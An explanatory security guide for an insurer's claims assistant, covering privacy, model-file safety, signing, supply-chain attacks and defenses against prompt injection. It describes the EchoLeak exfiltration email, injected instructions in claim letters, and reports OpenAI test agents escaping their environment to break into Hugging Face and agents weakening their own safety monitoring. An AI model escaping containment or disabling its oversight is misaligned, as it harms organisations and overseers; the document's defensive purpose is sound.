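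The cheapest protection is to remove sensitive details from the data. The NSA recommends data masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic false ones. But an unusual injury, an occupation and a small town can together identify a claimant even when the name is masked. Differential privacy addresses this risk by limiting how much any one record can affect the model.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, let M be a training procedure that involves random choices, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such D, D′ and S:

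P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, including one claimant's letter can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, about 2.72. Suppose that training without the letter has a 1% chance of producing a model that correctly predicts the claimant's diagnosis. With the letter, the chance is at most 2.72%. An attacker who starts with even odds that the letter was in the data can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%. At ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

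The term δ allows for rare outcomes in which that limit fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published one random claim in full could qualify.

The definition protects one record, so the insurer must decide what counts as a record. If each letter is a record, a claimant with five letters is protected only at ε = 5, where the multiplier is 148. Treating all of one claimant's letters as a single record would be better.

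The training program limits how far any record can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, this makes training language models less stable and requires much larger batches of data and more computation. VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with this method and released in 2025. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives its privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, or stretch of training text.

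The loss of accuracy is large. Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* reports that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Google's *VaultGemma 1B* model page lists a score of 39.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, where random guessing scores 25%.

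Google's own test found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. Their argument is consistent with the model's differential privacy guarantee, which gives less protection to text that recurs across many sequences.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only Google's training text, so to protect its claimants the insurer would also have to fine-tune with differential privacy and accept a further loss of accuracy. It should first ask whether the assistant needs to learn from real claims. If the assistant can work from the relevant policy and a written guide for handlers, the personal data stays in files that the insurer can restrict or delete.

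### Whose permissions apply when a model reads a file

In a retrieval system, a program searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the prompt, which the model uses to answer. Anything in the prompt may appear in the answer, even if the system prompt contains confidentiality instructions. The system must therefore check permissions before a passage reaches the model.

The common shortcut is to connect the system through one account that can read everything. Every employee who can ask a question then has, in effect, that account's access. A new salesperson could ask about a customer's injury and get an answer drawn from a medical report, because the account can open it. The log would not show who had asked, because everyone shares the same account.

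A safer system passes along the identity of the person asking and retrieves only documents that person could open directly. The search index usually holds its own copies of the text, so each copy needs the original's access list, updated when permissions change. If the index refreshes only overnight, an employee who leaves the injury team in the morning can still read injury files through the assistant for the rest of the day. For sensitive files, the system should check the original's permissions at each request. Saved answers need protection too, and the NSA advises classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input.

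These checks enforce whatever permissions the organisation already has, including mistaken ones. A salary spreadsheet that someone shared with the whole company years ago may have stayed private only because nobody knew where to look, and a good search tool will find it. It's worth correcting such permissions before connecting a document store, and starting with a few well-kept collections.

The rule is harder to apply to the claims assistant, because it responds to letters instead of questions from staff. The handler who receives a draft may be entitled to open thousands of policies, so the handler's permissions are too broad to limit what the assistant reads. The application should give the assistant only the policy linked to the case, and take that link from the claims system, where staff have matched the letter to a customer. If the application relied on the policy number in the letter,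 a claimant could quote a neighbour's number and bring the neighbour's file into the prompt.

### EchoLeak

Data can leak even when permissions are correct and the user is entitled to see it. One example is the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract internal data by sending a single crafted email, without logging in and without the recipient clicking anything. The email contained instructions for the model. If Copilot read them while it had access to private material, it could put some of that material in a web address, and a request to that address would send the data to the attacker. The attack got past several safeguards, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injection.

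Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft had fixed it and that there was no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak is therefore evidence only that a company could lose data this way.

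Willison attributes such leaks to a combination of private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. The claims assistant has all three, since it reads policy files and letters, and its drafts go back to claimants. The insurer can't do without the letters, but it can limit the assistant to one policy at a time. The application can also remove links and remote images from drafts, and send the drafts only to the address on file.

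### What data loss prevention can recognise

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content at points where it might leave the organisation. It may run on a laptop, in the browser, or on a network gateway that decrypts web traffic. When an employee submits a prompt or uploads a file to a chatbot, the software compares the content with its rules. It can then record the event, warn the employee, remove the sensitive part or block the transfer.

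| Method | What it would catch at the insurer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Policy numbers and bank card numbers | An injury described in ordinary words |
| Exact matching against customer records | A real customer's date of birth next to their name | A misspelt name, or a customer not yet on the list |
| Document fingerprints | Paragraphs copied from a closed claim | A summary of the same claim |
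| Sensitivity labels | A file that someone has marked as restricted | A restricted file that nobody labelled |
| Trained classifiers | Text that resembles a medical letter | Unfamiliar wording; they also flag harmless text |

All of these methods search for recognisable content, and none can reliably determine what a text would reveal to someone who knows the people involved. A handler might ask a chatbot whether a roofer from a named village could have broken both wrists in a fall from a ladder. The roofer's neighbours would know who the question was about, even though it contains no policy number.

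DLP also works only on traffic it can inspect. It doesn't cover personal phones, and a check in the browser won't detect a server that calls a model provider directly. When a vendor adds an AI feature to approved software, the data may travel from the vendor's servers to a model without crossing the insurer's network. DLP is therefore best at catching employees who carelessly paste recognisable records from a work device.

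Rules that ignore the destination will interfere with routine work, because handlers use policy numbers all day. The insurer could block customer records from going to personal chatbot accounts but allow and log them in an approved tool. If the warning names that tool, handlers will know what to use instead.

The assistant's drafts are easier to check than prompts. The insurer knows who each letter is for, so the application can hold back any draft that contains another customer's name or policy number. This would catch some successful prompt injections as well as accidental mix-ups. To test both checks, security staff can add a few invented customers to the database, put their details into a draft addressed to someone else, and paste the same details into a public chatbot from a work laptop. They should count how many attempts the software stopped and how many alerts somebody read.

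## Controlling model files, software components and releases

The claims assistant began with a file that two analysts downloaded from a public website. Even perfect control over its own data would not protect the insurer from that file or the software that loads it. The insurer has to check both before use, and then make sure that the versions it runs are the ones it checked.

### Why loading a model file can run code

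A program saves a model by turning it into a sequence of bytes, and loads it by rebuilding the model from those bytes. Many models built in the programming language Python use a format called pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which Python carries out in order.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains which instructions in a model file are dangerous. One type fetches a function from the software on the machine, and another runs that function with inputs taken from the file. Harmless files use these instructions to reassemble the parts of a model, but a malicious file can use them to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and run a command during loading, before anyone uses the model. The command has the same access as the person who loaded the file, which on an analyst's laptop could include the shared drive and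 saved passwords.

Banning pickle isn't enough, because other ways of saving models also let an attacker insert code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists joblib and H5 among them.

The safetensors format removes this danger. A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no instruction for calling a function. But a backdoor in the weights survives conversion from pickle, because the converted file contains the same weights. The format also doesn't cover the other files that come with a model, such as its configuration and the template that wraps each request. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software will run if the user allows it. The insurer should refuse such code unless someone has reviewed it.

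### How common unsafe and malicious files are

Hugging Face runs the largest public model hub. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 of its repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and downloaded more than 1,000 times a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file was downloaded 7.2 million times a month. The share is probably higher among older repositories, which the study left out. *PickleBall* (2025), which followed the hub over a longer period, found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. It also found that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so users can still download the unsafe copy by mistake.

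Malicious files are much rarer. Hugging Face's own scanner had labelled 8,859 of the files: 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand, along with 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result, and found nothing malicious. However, they chose popular repositories, and an attacker can publish a malicious file in an obscure one for free. Their result is reassuring about well-known models, but it doesn't show how common malicious files are among the models an analyst might find through a search engine.

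### What a scanner's alert is worth

Suppose that the insurer's staff download 1,000 model files in a year and that 2 are malicious. The security team's scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 malicious files (0.9 × 2) and about 20 harmless ones (0.02 × 998). The team will therefore get about 22 alerts, of which roughly 1 in 12 will be correct. There is also a 19% chance that the scanner misses at least one of the malicious files.

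These numbers are invented, and the 2% is generous. In Qin and colleagues' study, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan. DITTO, their own scanner, traces what a file would do without running it and asks an LLM whether that looks like ordinary model loading. Its false-alarm rate averaged 0.7%, and it missed none of 92 malicious files. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 downloads.

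| Scanner | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scanner (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%) | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| PickleScan's false alarm rate, assuming it catches 90% | 1.8 | 253 | 0.7% |
| DITTO's rates | 2 | 7 | 22% |

DITTO's figures may be optimistic because its developers also assembled the benchmark. An attacker might also try to mislead the LLM, which reads text taken from the suspect file.

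If each alert takes an hour to investigate, the invented scanner's false alarms would take the team about three working days a year, which is tolerable. At PickleScan's rate, they would take more than six weeks. PickleScan's alerts are also slow to resolve because they name a risky function without showing how the file uses it. An analyst who has dismissed a hundred alerts will probably dismiss the next one without much thought, and a business unit that waits a week for each false alarm has a reason to download its models at home. A high false alarm rate can therefore leave the insurer less protected than it would expect from the scanner's detection rate.

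The best remedy is to scan fewer files. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 downloads are safetensors files and the insurer accepts them without a code scan. Both malicious files are then among the remaining 100, where the hypothetical scanner raises about four alerts, about half of them correct. The insurer can ask staff to use the safetensors copy wherever one exists. Converting a pickle file means loading it, so if a model comes only in that format, the platform team can convert it on a disposable machine with no network connection or passwords.

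PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, can let a model file call only functions on a permitted list when it loads. Restricted loading blocks many attacks but rejects some harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, one such loader refused 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

### Signing a model

Once the insurer has accepted a model, it needs to know that nobody has changed the files since. Model signing does this with hashes, the same short codes that protect its training datasets. For the claims assistant, it would work as follows:

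1. The release program computes a hash of every file that the assistant needs.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key.
3. The model registry stores the signed list next to the files.
4. The production server downloads the files, checks that the expected signer signed the list, recomputes the hashes, and refuses to load the model if anything differs.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a specification for signing models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites NVIDIA's statement that it follows this specification to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue.

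The fourth step is easy to weaken. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes a verification system with a mode that reports a failed check but still starts the model. According to the paper, this mode is meant for a limited migration period and does not guarantee integrity. The server must also check who signed the model, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key.

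A stolen signing key is as dangerous as a stolen password, so Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. As *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains, the signer logs in, and an authority checks the login and issues a certificate for one use. Sigstore records each signing in a log that nobody can rewrite, so an organisation can look for signatures it never made. An organisation that doesn't want its releases in a public log can use ordinary keys or certificates instead.

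A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the named signer signed, but not that they are safe. If the developer of the insurer's base model unknowingly trained it on poisoned data, the backdoored weights would still have a valid signature.

The signature covers only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that used templates and other accompanying files, which publishers often leave unsigned because they expect to edit them. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack. The claims assistant's list should therefore include the template and system prompt as well as the weights.

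Any change to the weights also invalidates the signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers must hash and sign a model again after fine-tuning or quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). According to the paper, repeating this at every stage is impractical for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte. The claims assistant is far smaller, so the insurer can run the check each time the server starts.

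Identical model files can behave differently if the software around them has changed. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a tool that records the versions of selected software packages along with the model's hash, and checks both before loading the model. Dhekne describes the tool as a complement to malware detection and safe file formats.

### The bill of materials and the registry

An AI bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a system. For the claims assistant, it would name the base model and its exact version, the version of the claims dataset, the fine-tuning code and every software package, with a hash for each. CycloneDX, an international standard for software bills of materials, has a format for models and datasets. An organisation deciding what to list can also use NIST's guidance for AI developers, which identifies the model artifacts that are critical for security.

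When somebody announces that a package or model is malicious, the insurer has to find out within the hour whether any of its systems use it. The list helps with this, though it doesn't prevent anything by itself. Without it, staff have to search every server, and they may miss a package that was installed automatically by another package.

The model registry controls what reaches production. The platform team brings the downloaded model into a separate area, checks it, and records its origin and hashes in the registry. After fine-tuning, the new model gets its own entry, linked to the base model and the dataset. The release program signs the model only after someone who did not build it has reviewed the test results and approved the release. A slow approval queue will lead people to bypass the registry, so the insurer should let small, reversible changes through if they pass automatic tests.

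Production servers must load only models that are approved in the registry. If an analyst can copy weights straight onto a server, the registry lists only the models that people remembered to register. Going back to the previous approved version should not need a new approval.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

The software that runs a model is as exposed to attack as the model file. In 2026, attackers twice put password-stealing code into LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface.

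On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which most Python software installs its components. They had obtained a publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the build process had automatically installed a compromised version of Trivy. Security tools therefore belong in the bill of materials along with other components.

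PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer period fits the download count better, since at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000. The number of victims is less certain. SC Media reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK of 2,500 affected organisations, but CloudSEK says the figure is a reconstruction that needs independent verification.

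The second attack followed from a mistake. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. On 27 May, someone published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

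LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release, and approval had to come from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and, on 21 October, used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

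The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the incident, cautions that this figure includes automatic copies, so it isn't a count of infected machines. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

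Several controls would have protected LiteLLM's users, though not all in both attacks.

- **Locked versions.** A lock file lists the exact version and hash of each package, so an installation can't pick up a new release unnoticed. It would have worked both times for anyone who did not update the file during the attack. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March simply took the latest version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle with fixed versions, were unaffected in March, but in October the attacker replaced the public images too.
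- **A waiting period.** PyPI suggests refusing packages less than, for example, three days old. PyPI removed both sets of malicious packages within three hours, so even one day would have been enough. Urgent security fixes need a way around the delay.
- **Signatures.** In March the attackers uploaded the packages directly, without going through LiteLLM's normal release process. A signed record of that process would have exposed them, but LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for this only afterwards. In October, signatures were no help, because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.
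- **Safetensors and model scanning.** Neither would have helped, because the malicious code was in a software package and not in a model file.

After the October attack, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with one-time certificates. This removes a key that could be stolen, but an attacker who controls the release process can still get a valid certificate. Reviewers of the public source code would also have missed the attack. Park notes that the official source for the affected version was clean because the attacker had made the pipeline build from a different repository.

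The insurer can learn more from how LiteLLM's release approval failed. If it relaxes its own approval rule to meet a deadline, it should record an exception with an end date and watch releases more closely until then. Nobody should do daily work from the account that can switch off the rule, or store that account's token in an experimental tool.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They carried out more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI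 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities.

Companies that download models from the hub seem to have escaped harm, but intruders with more access could have replaced a popular model. A company that had recorded the model's hash earlier could have detected the swap when downloading the same version again. A first-time user would have needed the developer's signature, made with a key that the hub doesn't hold, because the intruders could also have replaced any hash published on the hub. If Hugging Face had used narrow, short-lived credentials, the agents could have done less with the ones they obtained.

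The agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment also shows why registries need protection. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, identifies as a package proxy made by JFrog. A package proxy fetches software from the internet for machines without direct access, and many organisations store their approved components in the same kind of product. Because almost every machine can reach the registry and it can reach the internet, the insurer should patch it as urgently as any system exposed to outsiders and limit the addresses it can contact.

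### Who can copy the weights

Signing a model doesn't stop anyone from copying it. The standard reference on model theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

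| Level | Attacker that the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues wrote for companies that develop the most advanced models, where a thief would gain something very expensive to make. Even these companies may be well short of the highest security level. A speaker in FAR.AI's undated talk *Security* guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that no company discloses this.

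SL2, with some of SL3's protections against insiders, is a sensible target for an ordinary company that fine-tunes a model. SL4 and SL5 would cost far more than the model is worth. The insurer's fine-tuned weights may have memorised claims, but a thief who wants those claims would do better to attack the claims database, so there is little reason to guard the weights more heavily than the database.

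The insurer can keep the weights only in the registry and on the production servers. The server's account can read them but not change them, and two or three named people can download them, with each download logged. Security staff can also set an alert for large transfers, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. But many teams fine-tune by training an adapter, a small separate file that holds only the changes to the model. The alert would miss this file, which may be small enough to email but contains everything the model learned from the claims. The insurer should restrict access to the adapter as tightly as access to the full model.

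A company that only rents a model through a provider's service has no weights to guard, so the levels apply to its provider. The company's most valuable secret is the key that lets its programs use the service. Thieves use such access to run models at the victim's expense, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. LiteLLM can also store the keys for all of a company's providers in one database, so one compromised server may expose them all. The company should give each application its own key with a spending limit, and revoke a key as soon as anyone suspects a leak. If the company fine-tunes a rented model through the provider's service, the provider holds the resulting weights, so the contract should state who at the provider can read them and when the provider will delete them.

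## Controlling deployed models and agents

Signing and scanning establish which model the insurer runs, but they don't check the letters that arrive afterwards. Once the claims assistant is in service, the insurer has to limit who can use it and what it can access.

### One claim, from login to payment

A claimant writes that a burst pipe has ruined a kitchen and asks for €6,000. A claims handler logs in, opens the case and asks the assistant for a draft. The claims application passes the request to a gateway, a service that handles all the company's calls to language models. The gateway forwards it to the model, which uses a tool to read the policy and then writes the draft. The handler approves the draft, and the payment system sends the money.

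| Point | Control | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A password and a second factor, plus a check that the handler works on this case | An intruder on the handler's laptop uses a session that is already open |
| Gateway | A log of every call, and limits on how many calls each application can make | A team calls the model provider directly with its own key |
| Model | A tested version, with a filter on incoming text | The letter contains an instruction that the filter misses |
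| Tools | A short list of narrow tools, such as "read the policy for this case" | Someone adds a general tool that can run any database query |
| Handler | A comparison of the draft with the letter | The handler approves without reading |
| Payment system | A check of payee and amount against its own records | It pays whatever the claims application requests |

The gateway holds the keys to the model provider's service, so individual applications never need them. Its limits slow down an attacker who sends hundreds of hostile letters and stop a faulty agent from repeating the same call all night, but they won't stop a single hostile letter. This works only if the gateway is the sole route to the models, so the insurer should block direct connections from its servers to model providers and withdraw any provider keys that teams already hold. The gateway needs protection too, because many companies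 use LiteLLM as their gateway, and attackers compromised that package twice in 2026.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. As in a retrieval system, the policy database should therefore receive both the handler's identity and the assistant's, and return only what both are allowed to see.

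The payment system can still stop a fraud that all the earlier controls missed. It should compare the payee's bank account with the one on file and confirm that a named handler approved the exact amount. If the bank details changed recently, someone can phone the claimant on a number the insurer had before the change.

### Why filters do not settle prompt injection

A filter is usually a small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. Like the LLM it protects, it has trouble telling instructions from data. A dishonest claimant may write something that sounds just as ordinary as an honest claimant's "please pay the full amount to my builder". The email in the EchoLeak attack got past a classifier of this kind.

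Filters can also stop agents from completing their tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Under attack, the agent completed 61% of its tasks with no defence and only 32% with a detector. It completed more with milder defences: 66% when the developers marked the untrusted text, and 70% when they repeated the user's request. These figures don't measure how many attacks each defence stopped.

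A filter may stop most attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 100, that is 63%. Suppose the insurer adds a filter that blocks 95% of the letters that would have worked. The success rate per attempt falls to 0.05%, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls to about 5%. With 1,000 attempts, it rises to 39%.

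Real attempts are rarely independent. The same letter sent 100 times may fail every time, but an attacker who learns from each reply will do better than the formula predicts. A single claimant can't send hundreds of letters without attracting attention, but a fraud ring can spread them over many claims. The ring can also test letters privately, because the assistant's base model is public.

*AutoDojo* (2026) independently measured how often attacks succeed. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 59% of the time, and attacks that the benchmark generated succeeded 52% of the time. For newer small models under defences that restrict an agent's actions, many of the rates are below 2%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once if the rate is 1.8%, and a 26%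 chance if it is 0.3%.

Benchmark rates are averages over many tasks, so the insurer should also test its own assistant with hostile letters. It will need many of them, because even if 300 different letters all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, there is a 5% chance that all 300 would fail.

### Separating the letter from the power to act

It is safer to assume that some injections will work and to limit what they can achieve. The best-known design for this is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two LLMs. For the burst pipe, it would go as follows:

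1. The privileged LLM sees the handler's request but never the letter. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: read the letter, extract the date and cause of the damage, fetch the policy for this case, draft a decision.
2. The quarantined LLM reads the letter. It has no tools and only supplies the values that the plan calls for.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
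4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy written in code, which allows or refuses the call on the basis of those labels.

A hidden line in the letter can't add a step to the plan, because the LLM that writes the plan never reads the letter. The line can still corrupt a value. If the letter supplies a new bank account number, the label records where the number came from, and the security policy can block payments to that account.

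In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5 when it ran under CaMeL with the policy checks switched off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent's usefulness collapsed. *AutoDojo* also found a loss of usefulness. GPT-4o-mini completed 67% of ordinary tasks with no defence, while some models completed fewer than 30% under CaMeL and similar designs. This loss may be avoidable, since *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for another design, RANDORI.

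CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the privileged LLM writes its plan before it has seen any data. Developers often leave these descriptions out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to several agents working together, describes writing them as a modest, one-time job. The work should be manageable for the claims assistant, which has few tools.

The results in *INFUSE* (2026) are less encouraging. *INFUSE* tested five models with a CaMeL-style control and with Progent, another way of restricting an agent's privileges, and neither clearly reduced the success of attacks. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured for it. These conclusions cover only the paper's own versions of the controls, applied at the level of the command line. An agent can do almost anything with a command line, which may leave tool-by-tool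 checks with little to restrict, but the insurer has no reason to give its assistant a command line.

CaMeL can't help much when the user wants a document to determine what the assistant does. If a handler tells the assistant to pay the repair bill attached to a letter, the payee and amount have to come from the attachment. CaMeL's developers don't count such payments among the attacks it is meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that they mark a limit of the whole approach, because four independent systems failed on the same kinds of case.

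A letter can also mislead the quarantined LLM about the facts. If the LLM extracts "sudden leak" from a letter that describes years of damp, the plan will run correctly but recommend a payment that the policy excludes. A dishonest claimant could get the same result by lying, though, and the insurer already employs people to check for that.

Another limitation is that CaMeL judges each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to require, for example, that the assistant eventually close every fraud referral it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. This check can enforce such rules, and it rejects a bad plan before any work is wasted.

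### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies will build CaMeL for a single claims assistant. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a rule they can apply without new software. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

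An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The claims assistant has all three, as well as the three similar properties that Willison blames for leaks such as EchoLeak. The insurer could take away the policy files and use the assistant only to sort letters by type. Or it could hold every draft until a handler has checked it. Meta counts an agent as having only two of the properties if a person must validate its messages, so the assistant would then comply, provided handlers actually check the drafts.

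A team can appear to satisfy the rule but miss its purpose by splitting a task between sessions. Suppose one session reads the letter and writes notes, and a new session reads the notes and opens the policy file. It may seem that neither session has all three properties, but an instruction copied from the letter into the notes reaches the session that can see private data. The team should therefore limit the notes to fixed fields, such as a date and an amount, or treat them as untrusted input.

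Meta supports the rule with worked examples, not measurements. It also says the rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response. A false recommendation to pay is misinformation of this kind, and it is the fraud the insurer most needs to prevent.

### When people approve without reading

Both the Rule of Two and the insurer's process rely on a person to approve what the agent proposes. Critics object that people approve such requests without reading them. Meta acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a user "blindly confirming" a warning, but offers no figures on how often it happens.

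The objection is plausible. If a handler approves 60 drafts a day and 1 in 3,000 is manipulated, the handler will see a manipulated draft about once every ten working weeks. By then, the handler will have learned to expect the drafts to be fine. Suppose that handlers catch 60% of manipulated drafts, and that 1% of hostile letters produce one. Then 0.4% of hostile letters lead to a wrong payment, and the chance that at least one of 100 hostile letters succeeds is 33%. Approval reduces the losses, but the insurer also needs controls that don't depend on anyone's attention.

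Handlers will read more carefully if they have fewer things to approve. The assistant can look up the policy and save drafts without asking, because mistakes there are easy to undo, but a payment or a refusal letter needs approval. Holding payments for a day makes them easier to reverse. If the insurer lets small payments through automatically, it needs a daily limit for each payee and for the whole system, since an attacker could split a large sum into small payments.

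The approval screen should show the original letter next to the payee and amount from the company's own records. It should not rely on the assistant's explanation, because a manipulated model can generate a persuasive reason for a manipulated draft. Each approval should cover only that payee and amount, so any later change to either requires a new approval.

### Accounts for software

A non-human identity is an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person. An assistant that reads policy files for case handlers should get a new token from an identity service each time a handler opens a case, rather than use an account that can open every file. The token identifies the assistant, the handler and the case, lets the assistant read one policy, and expires after ten minutes. Someone who stole the token could read only that policy, and only until the token expired.

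An attacker who controls the claims application can keep requesting new tokens. The identity service should issue tokens only for cases that a handler has open, and raise an alert when one handler seems to be opening hundreds of them.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An agent's account should therefore not be able to change the agent's own controls. The claims assistant must not be able to edit its permissions or system prompt, switch off its log, or deploy a new version of itself. This matters most for agents that maintain software, because their normal work may include editing the settings that restrict them. Security staff can test the rule by logging in as the agent and trying to turn off the monitoring.

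### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after taking over several employees' computers and misusing an internal AI tool. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's account. In September, a software engineer who thought he was interviewing for a job downloaded a malicious "assignment" onto his work computer. On 20 October, the attacker used that computer and the AI tool to take over the computers of two colleagues who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold cryptocurrency.

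One colleague's computer held a token with permission to deploy containers (packaged programs ready to run on a server). On 29 October, the attacker used the other colleague's computer and the stolen credentials to deploy a container, then ran a script that started the theft. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP.

Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains how the attacker misused the AI tool, so the theft is not a confirmed case of prompt injection. The attacker may have used prompt injection, or may simply have used an engineer's login to the tool, if that login normally gave the engineer some control over colleagues' machines. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that access was part of the problem.

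Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The other steps were familiar, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the morning after the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attacker seems to have got the money by controlling software that could submit withdrawals.

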